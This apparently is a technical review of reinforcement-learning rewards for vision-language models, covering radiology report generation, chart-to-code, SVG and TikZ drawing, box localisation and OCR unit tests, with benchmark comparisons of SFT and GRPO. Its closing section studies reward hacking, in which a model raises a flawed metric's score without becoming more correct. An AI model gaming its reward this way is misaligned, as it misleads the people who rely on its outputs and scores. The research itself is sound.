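The full system in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) raised clinical F1 by 22.1 points, apparently compared with an earlier model that scored 34.6. Only about 12 of those points seem to come from the rewards, because the system scored 44.7 after cross-entropy training and 56.7 with either reward.

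Delbrouck and colleagues used RadGraph for their own reward. RadGraph labels each observation as present, uncertain or absent, so "effusion" and "no effusion" don't match, and the reward needs no separate contradiction detector. CheXbert F1 on five common conditions rose from 44.8 after cross-entropy training to 62.2 with the reward, while BLEU-4 rose only from 10.5 to 11.4.

A stricter version of the reward worked less well. It gave credit for a term linked to another only if the reference report linked the same two terms in the same way. CheXbert F1 reached only 51.4, perhaps because too few of the model's statements earned any credit.

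### Preference pairs without new labels

Preference training can also use clinical metrics instead of radiologists to select the better report in each pair. *CheXalign* (2024) did this for CheXagent, a chest X-ray VLM. Using GREEN to select the reports, DPO raised the model's GREEN score on CheXpert Plus from 24.8% to 32.2%. A length-controlled version of GREEN rose only from 20.2% to 22.2%, so much of the gain came with a change in report length. When the training method also controlled for length, the length-controlled score reached 26.8%.

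*CheXPO* (2025) builds its pairs from cases that the model gets wrong and adds counterfactual explanations. Without additional expert annotation, its model outperformed general and medical VLMs on several kinds of questions about chest X-rays. Those tests did not involve writing full reports.

### The same model before and after GRPO

Gundersen and colleagues provide one of the clearest comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning. They took RadVLM, which they had fine-tuned on more than a million image-text pairs, and trained it for another 300 steps with GRPO. The reward was RadCliQ with its sign reversed, because a lower RadCliQ is better. They also applied GRPO directly to Qwen3-VL, the general model from which RadVLM started. The table gives scores on MIMIC-CXR reports, in percent.

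| Training | BERTScore | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL) | 42.0 | 35.3 | 20.4 | 10.8 | 21.9 |
| GRPO only | 55.8 | 47.4 | 22.3 | 22.5 | 25.8 |
| SFT only (RadVLM) | 53.3 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 59.2 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 |

GRPO improved every score of the fine-tuned model. RadCliQ combines BERTScore, a CheXbert similarity and RadGraph F1, so gains on those metrics mainly show that the training worked as intended. GREEN was not part of the reward, so its rise from 29.1% to 32.7% is better evidence that the reports improved. That rise corresponds to a drop from about 2.4 to about 2.1 significant errors per matched finding. The average report shrank from 207 characters to 171, so longer reports can't explain the rise.

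The macro-averaged CheXbert score, which gives rare conditions as much weight as common ones, rose by only 2.9 points. Another chest X-ray model, LLaVA-Rad, scored 39.2% on the same metric without this training.

### Can reinforcement learning replace SFT?

GRPO alone gave Qwen3-VL a higher BERTScore and RadGraph F1 than SFT did, but SFT scored 3.3 points higher on GREEN and 8.2 points higher on macro-averaged CheXbert F1. GRPO barely improved on the original model's macro-averaged score. This may be because the original model rarely mentions uncommon findings, and GRPO can only reinforce statements that the model already produces in some of its samples.

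Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, also compared SFT with reinforcement learning on MIMIC-CXR, starting from the same Qwen3-VL model. SFT achieved a RadGraph F1 of 23.6%, compared with 19.8% for reinforcement learning alone. They suggest that RadGraph is sensitive to exact wording, which SFT directly trains the model to reproduce. Reinforcement learning scored slightly higher on BERTScore and on similarity of CheXbert labels.

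SFT followed by reinforcement learning scored best on all their metrics, with a RadGraph F1 of 26.7%. It also had more training, with three epochs of SFT and two of reinforcement learning, compared with three epochs for each method alone. Both groups' results support using SFT first, but they differ on how much reinforcement learning can achieve without it.

### Locating findings

Gundersen and colleagues trained separate versions of the model to draw bounding boxes. The reward matches each predicted box to at most one reference box and gives credit in proportion to their IoU. Extra boxes and missed objects lower the reward. The test metric, mAP@0.5, counts a box with an IoU of 0.45 as a miss, while the reward gives it partial credit, so the model can learn from a box that is nearly right.

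| Training | Anatomy | Abnormalities | Phrases, MS-CXR | Phrases, PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen3-VL) | 11.1 | 5.1 | 19.0 | 10.7 |
| GRPO only | 79.0 | 36.0 | 79.4 | 55.3 |
| SFT only (RadVLM) | 82.1 | 44.2 | 84.6 | 59.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 84.5 | 45.9 | 87.9 | 63.0 |

The last two columns measure how well the model finds the region that a phrase from a report describes. GRPO alone came close to SFT on anatomy but scored 8 points lower on abnormalities. Adding GRPO after SFT raised scores by another 1.7 to 4.0 points.

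The reward and the test both measure overlap with reference boxes. Using the same measure for both is less of a concern here than in report writing, because placing the box correctly is almost the whole task. A report can match the reference fairly well on RadGraph F1 and still contain a dangerous error.

### Does written reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which has helped a lot in mathematics. To teach RadVLM to do this, Gundersen and colleagues collected about 28,000 examples of reasoning from a much larger version of Qwen3-VL. After GRPO, the reasoning model's reports had a GREEN score of 32.9%, about the same as the 32.7% for the model that answered directly. The reasoning model was slightly worse at locating abnormalities, at 43.9% compared with 45.9%.

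The larger model was given the correct answer when it wrote the examples, so these examples may have trained RadVLM to justify an answer rather than find one. But Gundersen and colleagues also tried examples written without access to the answer and still found no benefit.

Musinguzi and colleagues argue that unchecked reasoning does not help. Their model lists regions of the chest, each with a bounding box and a description, before it writes the report. The reward measures how well the boxes overlap the reference boxes and scores the descriptions with RadGraph F1. A description earns credit only if its box overlaps the reference box with an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.25.

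Rewarding only the final report gave a RadGraph F1 of 21.0%, up only slightly from 20.4% before reinforcement learning. Rewarding only the reasoning gave 23.2%, and rewarding both gave 27.9%. These results support checking the reasoning steps, but they don't show that a model does better with reasoning than without it, because all three versions wrote out their reasoning. The method also requires a dataset with boxes and descriptions for each region, which Musinguzi and colleagues say exists only for chest X-rays.

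### A reward for fewer errors

Liu and colleagues at Microsoft Research trained their main model, UniRG-CXR, on far more varied data. They used four public collections with more than 560,000 studies from over 80 institutions. Besides the current image, the model's input can include the reason for the examination and the patient's previous scan and report.

After SFT, they trained the model with GRPO in two steps. The first reward was a weighted sum of BERTScore (0.370), similarity of CheXbert labels (0.253) and RadGraph F1 (0.377). The second step added half of

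1 / (number of errors + 1)

where CheXprompt, the GPT-based metric, counts the errors. This term rewards removing the last error much more than removing one of many. Going from one error to none raises the fraction from 0.5 to 1, while going from four to three raises it only from 0.20 to 0.25.

An experiment on MIMIC-CXR supports adding the CheXprompt reward. The number of errors per report fell steadily during training with this reward, but fluctuated without consistently improving when it was left out, even though the model was still training on the other clinical metrics. Using such metrics alone is therefore risky, because a model can learn to match the reference's labels and terms more closely without making fewer mistakes. The evidence isn't independent, though, since CheXprompt also counted the errors.

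CheXprompt also found fewer errors in UniRG-CXR's reports than in those of two other medical VLMs, MedVersa and MedGemma.

| Model | Reports with at most one error | Reports with four or more errors |
|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 21.3% | 14.8% |
| MedVersa | 16.1% | 32.3% |
| MedGemma | 3.1% | 43.5% |

UniRG-CXR improved on MedVersa mainly by producing a smaller share of very bad reports. Almost two thirds of its reports still had two or three errors. The three models differ in their training data and design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

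The way Liu and colleagues combined the rewards mattered too. Their overall score was the inverse of RadCliQ, so a higher score is better. It dropped by 4.9% when they used the combined reward in a single step without a penalty for drifting, and by 11.4% when they used a single metric as the reward. A general method that has a language model judge the reports scored 0.77, compared with 1.23 for UniRG-CXR. That comparison favours UniRG-CXR because it was trained on most of the components of RadCliQ.

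To test the model on unfamiliar hospitals, the researchers trained a version without one of the public collections and tested it on that collection and on 11,815 private studies. On the private studies, its inverse RadCliQ was 1.11, compared with 0.92 for MedGemma and 0.89 for MedVersa. Its advantage therefore doesn't depend on training on reports from the same source.

### The same F1 from a fifth of the data

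Lu and colleagues used CheXbert F1 itself as the reward. Their method, DiTPO, gives diagnostic words a larger share of each report's advantage. They also tried it on a fifth of the training images, drawn at random but weighted towards images whose sampled reports differed more in diagnosis. The table shows results on MIMIC-CXR, in percent.

| Training | Share of images used for reinforcement learning | CheXbert F1 | BLEU-4 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
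|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | – | 38.5 | 9.4 | – | – |
| GRPO | 100% | 50.7 | 7.4 | 24.6 | 26.1 |
| DiTPO | 100% | 51.6 | 12.5 | 28.9 | 31.1 |
| GRPO | 20% | 50.2 | 8.9 | 26.2 | 27.8 |
| DiTPO, selected images | 20% | 51.6 | 9.7 | 23.1 | 25.8 |

DiTPO reached a CheXbert F1 of 51.6% when trained on a fifth of the images, the same as when trained on all of them. One reason is that fewer groups of sampled reports had identical rewards, which give GRPO no training signal. Such groups made up 16.9% of the total for the selected images, compared with 35.5% for the full set.

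But the two models were equal only on the metric used as the reward. The model trained on a fifth of the images scored lower on the other two clinical metrics, by 5.8 points on RadGraph F1 and 5.3 points on GREEN. Lu and colleagues conclude that much of the data is redundant for clinical accuracy. These lower scores don't support that conclusion for DiTPO, although plain GRPO scored slightly higher on both metrics with less data.

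The gain over SFT is also hard to attribute to the reward alone. Lu and colleagues froze the language model during SFT, training only the image encoder and projector, but trained the whole model during reinforcement learning. Some of the 12-point increase in CheXbert F1 may come from training more weights.

A reward based only on CheXbert F1 doesn't measure whether a report is written like a radiologist's. With the selected images, this reward gave a CheXbert F1 of 51.4% but cut BLEU-4 to 4.6%, about half its value after SFT. Adding a small BLEU-2 reward from the start raised BLEU-4 to 8.1% and lowered F1 to 51.0%. Training on F1 first and adding the BLEU-2 reward later removed most of this conflict, giving a BLEU-4 of 9.7% and an F1 of 51.6%.

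On CheXpert Plus, some of the conflict between clinical accuracy and matching the reference wording remained. DiTPO had the highest CheXbert F1 of the models compared, at 35.5%, but its BLEU-4 was 5.8%, compared with 10.9% for the model with the next-best F1. A report with a low BLEU-4 can still be correct, but radiologists may take longer to check unfamiliar phrasing.

### Missed findings or false ones

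Two models can have the same F1 and make different kinds of mistakes. DiTPO had 57.6% recall and 51.9% precision with all the images, and 61.4% recall and 49.3% precision with a fifth of them. The second model missed fewer findings but reported more false ones. Which is better depends on what the report is for. A screening programme may accept false alarms to avoid missing disease, whereas a doctor confirming a diagnosis may need high precision.

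Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, let the user make this choice after training. Their clinical reward is

R = λ · precision + (1 − λ) · recall

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the model also receives as an input. During training, λ is random for each example, so the model learns to write differently for different values.

Suppose a cautious report has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.4, while a more inclusive one has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.7. With λ at 0.3, the cautious report receives a reward of 0.52 and the inclusive one 0.64. With λ at 0.8, the rewards are 0.72 and 0.54, so the cautious report receives the higher reward instead.

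On MIMIC-CXR, raising λ increased precision and reduced recall, as intended. F1 was highest at λ = 0.3, with 50.5% precision and 65.6% recall. Training without the clinical reward gave 54.6% precision but only 39.6% recall. The reward therefore helped mainly by making the model report more of the findings that were present, although a slightly larger share of the findings it reported was false. These figures come from CheXbert labels, and Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the reports with human readers.

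Mistakes are also more dangerous for some conditions than for others. *RadHiera* (Du, Yang and Li, 2025) gives more weight to critical conditions, such as a collapsed lung, when scoring the report's conclusion. Its reward also checks that every disease in the conclusion appears among the findings. CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR was 33.2% after SFT, 36.8% after GRPO with a general reward and 39.4% with the full reward.

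That F1 score doesn't weight conditions by severity, so it doesn't show whether the model missed fewer critical ones. The reward also subtracts the same amount for missing a collapsed lung as for reporting one that isn't there, although the consequences for the patient differ.

### Scores outside the reward

GREEN gives a partial check on whether training improved anything beyond the rewarded metrics. The table collects results from models whose reward did not include GREEN, with all scores in percent. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (Baba, Kishikawa and Kodera, 2026) trained MedGemma on the sum of a CheXbert score, RadGraph F1 and ROUGE-L.

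| Model and test set | Rewarded metric | GREEN |
|---|---|---|
| CheXagent with DPO, MIMIC-CXR | BERTScore, 85.6 → 86.9 | 24.9 → 28.5 |
| RadVLM with GRPO, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph F1, 19.0 → 25.8 | 29.1 → 32.7 |
| MedGemma, MIMIC-CXR | RadGraph F1, 20.9 → 29.9 | 38.8 → 37.7 |
| MedGemma, IU X-ray | RadGraph F1, 26.5 → 35.8 | 65.3 → 62.9 |

For MedGemma, RadGraph F1 rose by 9 points on both datasets while GREEN fell. The model had the highest GREEN scores before training, so it may have had less room to improve. Baba and colleagues then split the work among four copies of MedGemma: one for the left side of the chest, one for the right, one for the centre, and one that writes the final report. Training them together with the same reward raised GREEN by only 1.0 point on MIMIC-CXR and 0.6 on IU X-ray compared with the untrained single model.

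GREEN is not fully independent evidence either, because it relies on the same reference reports as the rewarded metrics. It also agreed only weakly with radiologists in Xu and colleagues' test.

### What clinicians found

In an early study, Miura and colleagues found through human evaluation that their system's reports were more complete and consistent than those of the baselines. Their model was much smaller and older than the VLMs that developers now train with GRPO.

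Liu and colleagues had four board-certified radiologists from the United States, Canada and India review reports on CheXpert Plus scans. The radiologists rated each report from 1 to 5 and marked errors. They saw the current and previous scans, so they could judge each report against the image, which avoids the main weakness of the automatic metrics.

| Model | Overall rating | Factual accuracy | Errors per report | Significant false findings | Significant omissions |
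|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniRG-CXR | 3.92 | 4.32 | 2.49 | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5 | 3.77 | 3.77 | 2.58 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| MedVersa | 3.56 | 3.88 | 3.11 | 0.43 | 1.18 |
| MedGemma | 3.41 | 3.81 | 3.33 | 0.53 | 1.28 |

UniRG-CXR did best in every column. Its lead was clearest in factual accuracy and false findings, but it made only slightly fewer errors in total than GPT-5, a general-purpose model. It still left out almost one significant finding per report. For one elderly patient, it mentioned only a small effusion and an opacity, both on the right. A radiologist listed six significant omissions, including an enlarged heart and an effusion on the left.

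Agreement among the radiologists was moderate, at 0.54. This figure averages three correlation measures over all pairs of readers, so it isn't directly comparable to the Kendall's τ values for automatic metrics. The study also seems to have been small. The published averages are consistent with 120 ratings per model, which would mean 30 scans if all four radiologists read each one. With that few ratings, the 0.15 gap in overall rating between UniRG-CXR and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance.

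The radiologists also ranked the models differently from RadCliQ. They rated GPT-5 above MedVersa and MedGemma overall, but on the private studies GPT-5 had the lowest inverse RadCliQ of the three, at 0.71. The two comparisons use different scans, so the disagreement isn't conclusive. But RadCliQ could plausibly penalise a general model for not writing in the style of the references, and exaggerate the advantage of a model trained to match them.

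The radiologist study also does not show how much of UniRG-CXR's quality comes from its reward, because the radiologists did not rate the same model after SFT alone.

Baba and colleagues showed six physicians 10 randomly chosen MIMIC-CXR images, each with the original radiologist's report and one from their four-part system, in random order and without saying which was which. The physicians' votes were almost evenly split, with a slight preference for the system's reports. Ten images are too few to include many rare or serious conditions, and on a normal scan even a standard template can be as good as a radiologist's report. The physicians also didn't see reports that MedGemma wrote before reinforcement learning, so their votes can't show whether the training improved its reports.

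## What happens when the output can be run, rendered or checked by a program?

Judging a radiology report takes a radiologist, but software can check some kinds of output. It can run the code a model writes for a chart and compare the resulting image with the original, measure how much a predicted box overlaps the reference box, or test whether a transcription contains a particular sentence. These tasks are a clearer test of whether cross-entropy is at fault, because an answer can pass the check without being worded like the reference.

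### Many programs for one picture

Suppose a bar chart shows 30 for one group and 50 for another. One program passes the numbers directly to the plotting command, while another stores them in a table and loops over the groups. Both draw the same chart, but if the first program is the reference, cross-entropy penalises a model for assigning higher probability to the second. A program that copies the reference but writes 80 instead of 30 draws the first bar at the wrong height, though it may differ from the reference by only one token.

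Comparing the pictures avoids both problems, but it can't directly supply a gradient for training a VLM. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* that a tool called DiffVG can compute how a picture changes as the coordinates of its shapes change. But a VLM writes coordinates and commands by picking one token after another, and no gradient passes through those discrete choices. Researchers therefore use the comparison as a reward, usually with GRPO.

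### A plateau in chart-to-code training

In *Breaking the SFT Plateau*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much a model that turns charts into code improves with more data when it is trained with cross-entropy alone. They collected tables from scientific papers and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write programs to plot them, which gave about 3 million pairs of charts and programs. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on six amounts of data, from 200,000 to 2.8 million pairs. Scores on 600 charts from the ChartMimic benchmark rose sharply up to 400,000 pairs and more slowly up to 1.6 million, and they did not improve between 2 million and 2.8 million.

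They continued training the model with GRPO, using a method they call MSRL, on 33,000 other charts. The reward has three parts:

- The textual reward compares details of the generated program with the reference program. Data values may be off by up to 5%, so 38 would count as correct for 40. Chart types and layout must match exactly, and titles and labels earn partial credit for similar spelling. Software first converts each program to a standard form so that coding style doesn't affect the score.
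- The execution reward is 1 if the program runs and 0 if it does not.
- For the visual reward, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL compares the drawn chart with the original on six aspects, including data, layout and style. A program that draws nothing earns 0.

The visual reward takes a lot of computation, so Ma and colleagues began with the textual reward and added the visual one later. In the table, the low-level score compares text, layout, chart type and colour, and the high-level score is GPT-4o's rating of the picture. All scores are percentages.

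| Training | Programs that run | Low-level score | High-level score | GPU-hours for reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.2 | 44.6 | 41.6 | – |
| SFT | 93.2 | 73.0 | 77.6 | – |
| Textual reward without SFT | 93.8 | 65.6 | 62.3 | – |
| SFT, then textual reward | 97.0 | 78.1 | 82.7 | 240 |
| SFT, then visual reward | 97.4 | 79.1 | 84.0 | 1,344 |
| SFT, then textual, then both | 96.5 | 78.6 | 83.8 | 576 |

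The last row shows the model that Ma and colleagues present as their main result. Its training used 22,000 charts in the first stage and 5,500 in the second. Doubling the second stage to 11,000 charts left the high-level score at 83.8.

Part of the rise from 77.6 to 83.8 comes from fewer crashes. Assuming a program that fails to run scores zero, the average among programs that ran rose from about 83.3 to 86.9, which accounts for a little over half of the gain. SFT raised the high-level score by 36 points, far more than reinforcement learning did.

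The model's skill carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles. All its training programs used the plotting library Matplotlib. On 150 images from the website of another library, Plotly, 90% of its programs ran, but its high-level score was only 35.9. The original Qwen2.5-VL scored 22.6.

### Is the loss or the data at fault?

Ma and colleagues attribute the plateau to cross-entropy weighting every token equally, although most of a plotting program is boilerplate and only a few tokens hold the data. Their experiments don't isolate this cause, because the reinforcement learning stage also used more carefully selected charts. They drew 130,000 candidates from the corpus, kept those from which software could easily extract the data, and had GPT-4.1-mini discard charts of poor visual quality, which left 33,000. Their main comparisons don't include a model trained with cross-entropy on these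 33,000 charts, so some of the gain could come from the selection.

The data probably don't explain all of the gain. Training on another 800,000 pairs from the same corpus with cross-entropy had brought no improvement. The textual reward alone then raised the high-level score to 82.7, although it checks only details already in the reference programs and uses no judge model. This suggests SFT had left some of the information in such programs unused.

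Even so, reinforcement learning changes several things at once. It emphasises the data values, trains the model on its own programs and makes the worse ones less likely. A comparison with cross-entropy that gives extra weight to the data values would have shown how much the emphasis alone contributes.

*Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Visual Feedback* (Dong, 2026) controls for the data better by training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on the same set of charts with several methods. The average of the low-level and high-level ChartMimic scores was 67.9 before training, 73.6 after SFT and 76.2 after GRPO with a reward for visual similarity. GRPO's advantage over SFT is smaller here, at 2.6 points, but a difference in training charts can't explain it.

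Self-distillation, another method, scored 77.0 without any visual reward. The model writes a program, and a copy of the model that can also see the reference code computes its own probabilities for each token of that program. Training moves the original model's probabilities towards the copy's. Like cross-entropy, this gives a signal at every token, but the tokens come from the model's own program, which doesn't have to match the reference word for word. The result suggests that token-level training can work well for charts when it doesn't force the model to copy the reference. Dong's full method scored 78.6. It shows the copy the rendered chart, gives more weight to the lines of code that caused visible defects, and adds a GRPO reward.

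Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Only with Images*, removed reference code from the reward. They argue that checking a drawing is much easier than writing the code for it, so a model can learn from images alone. During training, their model drew a chart, a larger VLM described how it differed from the original image, and the model tried again, for up to four turns in total. The table compares this method with SFT on reference code. Both methods used ChartMimic charts for training, and Plot2Code is a separate benchmark.

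| Measure | Before training | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartMimic, programs that run (%) | 68.8 | 69.0 | 97.8 |
| ChartMimic, overall score | 38.2 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
| ChartMimic, layout | 55.8 | 63.6 | 81.0 |
| ChartMimic, chart type | 36.5 | 60.5 | 53.6 |
| ChartMimic, colour | 26.9 | 51.9 | 46.4 |
| Plot2Code, programs that run (%) | 70.5 | 49.2 | 96.2 |
| Plot2Code, GPT-4o's rating of programs that ran | 4.82 | 5.02 | 4.61 |

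Reinforcement learning made the programs much more likely to run, including on unfamiliar charts, where SFT made them less likely to run. But when programs ran, the SFT model's tended to reproduce the chart more faithfully. If ChartMimic scores failed programs as zero, the SFT model's working programs average about 87 overall and the reinforcement learning model's about 66. The SFT programs that ran may have been for easier charts, so this comparison may somewhat overstate SFT's advantage.

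The weighting of the reward is a likely explanation. Visual similarity had a weight of only 0.2, while correct formatting and working code had a weight of 0.8. Successful use of the drawing tool could add up to 1 more point. The model improved most at what earned the most reward, so replacing cross-entropy with a check on the output doesn't guarantee more faithful charts.

### Vector graphics

An SVG file stores a picture as commands for drawing shapes, so a designer can enlarge or edit it. Rodriguez and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 1.7 million pairs of images and SVG programs. They then used reinforcement learning on about 16,000 images, sampling 64 programs for each, or roughly a million in total.

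Their method, RLRF, scores each program by drawing it. One part of the reward measures the difference between the two pictures pixel by pixel, and a variant compares only their edges. Another part uses image encoders to measure whether the pictures look alike overall. If L is the program's length in tokens and L_ref is the length of the reference program, the reward for short code is

1 − ( max(0, L − L_ref/2) / L_ref )²

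The length term gives a program 1 point if it is half as long as the reference, 0.75 if it is the same length, and 0 if it is 50% longer. Without this term, a model could keep improving the picture by adding more small shapes. LIVE, which optimises the shapes separately for each image, had the lowest pixel error in the comparison, at 2.2, but its programs were on average 18,300 tokens longer than the references.

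For the 7-billion-parameter model, the pixel error was 23.1 before training, 8.6 after SFT and 4.0 after SFT and RLRF. The programs were on average about 2,800 tokens longer than the references after SFT, but only about 250 longer after RLRF. RLRF without SFT gave an error of 14.2, because the model couldn't yet produce many good SVG programs. SFT used about 6,100 GPU-hours and RLRF about 2,300, so the gain from RLRF didn't depend on using more compute than SFT.

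As with MSRL, the two stages used different data. Rodriguez and colleagues selected detailed images with long programs for reinforcement learning. The test set also consists of complex images, so some of the improvement may come from training on images like those in the test. But they also report better results on emoji, font and icon collections the model had not trained on.

### Rewarding each step of a drawing

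A single score for the finished picture doesn't show which commands were good. Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Intermediate Renders for Image-to-Code Generation*, address this with a method called IR4RL. An unfinished SVG program usually becomes drawable once software adds the missing closing tags, so they draw the picture after every command. If F_j is its similarity to the target after command j, the reward for that command is

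Δ_j = F_j − F_(j−1)

Suppose the similarity is 0.2 for an empty canvas, 0.5 after a circle, 0.4 after a misplaced rectangle and 0.8 after a triangle. The rewards for the three commands are the changes in similarity, which are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.4. Plain GRPO would give every token in the program the same advantage, including those that draw the rectangle.

Each reward also applies to earlier tokens, shrinking by a factor of 0.9 for every token of distance. For a token that comes 5 tokens before the end of the rectangle command and 25 before the end of the triangle command, the total is

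0.9⁵ × (−0.1) + 0.9²⁵ × 0.4 = −0.059 + 0.029 = −0.030

IR4RL multiplies this by a weight and adds GRPO's usual advantage for the whole program. With a weight of 10, which worked best, the product is −0.30. If the program's advantage is 0.2, the token's total is −0.10, so training makes that token less likely even though the finished picture was better than average.

Kaduri and colleagues tested the method on SVG and on TikZ, a language for drawing scientific diagrams. Within each task, every method started from the same fine-tuned model. Rejection sampling means further cross-entropy training on the model's own best programs.

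| Training | SVG pixel error (lower is better) | SVG similarity (DINO) | SVG length in tokens | TikZ similarity (DreamSim) | TikZ code overlap with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.11 | 85.5 | 11,300 | 80.3 | 7.0 |
| Rejection sampling | 4.60 | 92.2 | 4,800 | 81.5 | 8.9 |
| GRPO, final picture only | 5.08 | 92.9 | 5,700 | 83.9 | 7.4 |
| Step rewards only | 2.27 | 95.9 | 3,500 | – | – |
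| IR4RL (both) | 1.17 | 97.5 | 2,500 | 86.9 | 3.1 |

The SVG figures are for illustrations, and results on icons were similar. Plain GRPO hardly changed the pixel error, but the step rewards more than halved it. People preferred IR4RL's SVG drawings to plain GRPO's in 74% of side-by-side comparisons and to SFT's in 93%.

The TikZ results show especially clearly that a model's output can become more correct while matching the reference's wording less. IR4RL's diagrams looked more like the targets than the SFT model's did, but its code overlapped less than half as much with the reference code. Choosing between the two models by code overlap would therefore select the one with worse diagrams. Part of the drop in overlap may come from program length, which fell from about 1,300 tokens to 600. Another measure of code similarity improved slightly.

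IR4RL has a narrower range of uses than plain GRPO because it needs unfinished programs that software can render, and shapes that stay in place as the program continues. Its advantage also shrinks when each model can generate many SVG candidates and keep the best, which suggests that training mainly made the model more likely to produce good programs it could already write.

### Overlap as a reward for boxes

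A program can check bounding boxes by computing their intersection over union (IoU) with the reference boxes. In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) reward a VLM for the average IoU of its boxes, counting any IoU below 0.5 as zero. They add a reward for high confidence in boxes that match an object and low confidence in those that don't, and another for the correct format.

The table shows their results with two sizes of Qwen2-VL and one result from an extended version of the work, *Visual-RFT++* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The scores are mean average precision in percent.

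| Test and model | Before | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 kinds of object, 4 training images each, 2B | 19.6 | 25.2 | 40.6 |
| The same test, 7B | 43.0 | 44.1 | 54.3 |
| 15 kinds of object absent from training, 2B | 9.8 | 13.6 | 31.3 |
| The same test, 7B | 26.3 | 25.7 | 35.8 |
| 17 kinds absent from training, 2B (extended version) | 9.6 | 16.7 | 27.9 |

Reinforcement learning beat SFT by 10 to 18 points, but the overlap reward may not explain the whole gap. Average precision ranks boxes by their confidence scores, and the reward trains those scores directly. The model also wrote out its reasoning before giving the boxes. Pretraining covers everyday objects such as cats and buses, so a few images may be enough to draw out an ability the VLM already has.

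In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found smaller gains with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL. They trained it to find objects from descriptions of their appearance or position, then tested it on descriptions that need outside knowledge, such as knowing which player is the goalkeeper. The model scored 63.2 after reinforcement learning with an IoU reward and 54.8 after SFT. On a standard detection test, it scored 21.1 after reinforcement learning and 17.8 after SFT.

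For images with several objects, one method multiplies the reward by the number of reference boxes divided by the number of predicted boxes, with this ratio capped at 1. If the image has two objects and the model draws eight boxes, it keeps a quarter of the reward. The average in *Visual-RFT* covers only the boxes that the model draws, so a model that draws one perfect box in an image with five objects earns the full IoU reward despite missing the other four.

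GRPO's advantage over SFT may depend on how much labelled data a developer has. RadVLM, which had more than a million training examples, located findings on chest X-rays better after SFT alone than after GRPO alone.

### Unit tests for documents

A scanned page can have more than one correct transcription. A caption can come before or after the paragraph beside it, and different LaTeX code can produce the same formula. Edit distance, a common score for transcriptions, counts the changes needed to turn the output into the reference. It can penalise a harmless change in the caption's position while giving partial credit to an output that puts the caption in the middle of a sentence.

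*olmOCR 2* (Poznanski, Soldaini and Lo, 2025) uses pass-or-fail unit tests of the transcription instead. A test may check that a phrase is present, that a page number is absent, that one passage comes before another, or that two table cells are next to each other. For formulas, software renders the output and compares the positions of the symbols. The reward is the fraction of tests passed, so a page that passes four of its six tests receives 0.67.

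Writing such tests by hand took hours, so Claude Sonnet 4 recreated real document pages as web pages, at about $0.12 each. The VLM trains on images of these recreated pages, so their source code is the correct answer even where Claude misread the original. Software produced 30,381 tests from 2,186 pages, about 14 per page.

After SFT on 268,000 pages, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.3% on the researchers' own benchmark. The score rose to 82.4% after reinforcement learning with the tests. Scores rose from 77.9% to 84.9% on tables and from 70.8% to 83.0% on recent mathematical papers. The tests may not account for the whole gain, because the final model averages the weights of six training runs and Poznanski and colleagues don't report SFT on the recreated pages. The reward also uses the benchmark's scoring rules, so the improvement is less surprising than one on an independent measure.

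Other developers have adapted the idea. *LightOnOCR* (2026) describes two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, one trained on an extended set of unit tests and the other on IoU rewards for locating parts of a page. *TexOCR* (2026) applies unit tests to the more specialised task of turning page images into LaTeX source. Its tests also check that citations match the page's bibliography and that references to figures and tables have valid targets. A reader comparing only the wording could easily miss errors in these links.

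Unit tests catch errors only in the parts of the output they cover. olmOCR 2's training pages have about 14 tests each, so many words on a page affect no test, and a transcription can receive the full reward even if it contains a wrong name or number.

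## How do models exploit a flawed measure of correctness?

Rewards other than unit tests also have gaps. Replacing cross-entropy with a reward removes the mismatch between predicting tokens and doing the task, but creates one between the reward and the task. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what it was meant to measure.

A reward metric's mismatch with correctness can do more damage than cross-entropy's. Cross-entropy trains a model on reference answers, which are usually right, whereas reinforcement learning trains it on its own answers and makes the highest-scoring ones more likely. If eight sampled reports are equally good, only the metric's errors separate their scores, so GRPO reinforces whichever reports the metric overrates. Over thousands of scans, the model's writing can shift towards the features that earn those inflated scores.

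### Very short reports

Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM with four rewards, starting from the same fine-tuned model each time. The rewards were RadCliQ (used in their main experiments), BERTScore, RadGraph F1 and GLEU (a metric similar to BLEU). The table gives scores on MIMIC-CXR in percent, and the last column gives the average report length in characters.

| Reward | BERTScore | CheXbert F1, micro | CheXbert F1, macro | RadGraph F1 | GREEN | Length |
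|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 53.3 | 49.0 | 30.5 | 19.0 | 29.1 | 207 |
| RadCliQ | 59.2 | 57.0 | 33.4 | 25.8 | 32.7 | 171 |
| BERTScore | 61.6 | 56.5 | 35.1 | 23.9 | 33.1 | 206 |
| GLEU | 59.2 | 56.0 | 35.1 | 25.3 | 33.7 | 209 |
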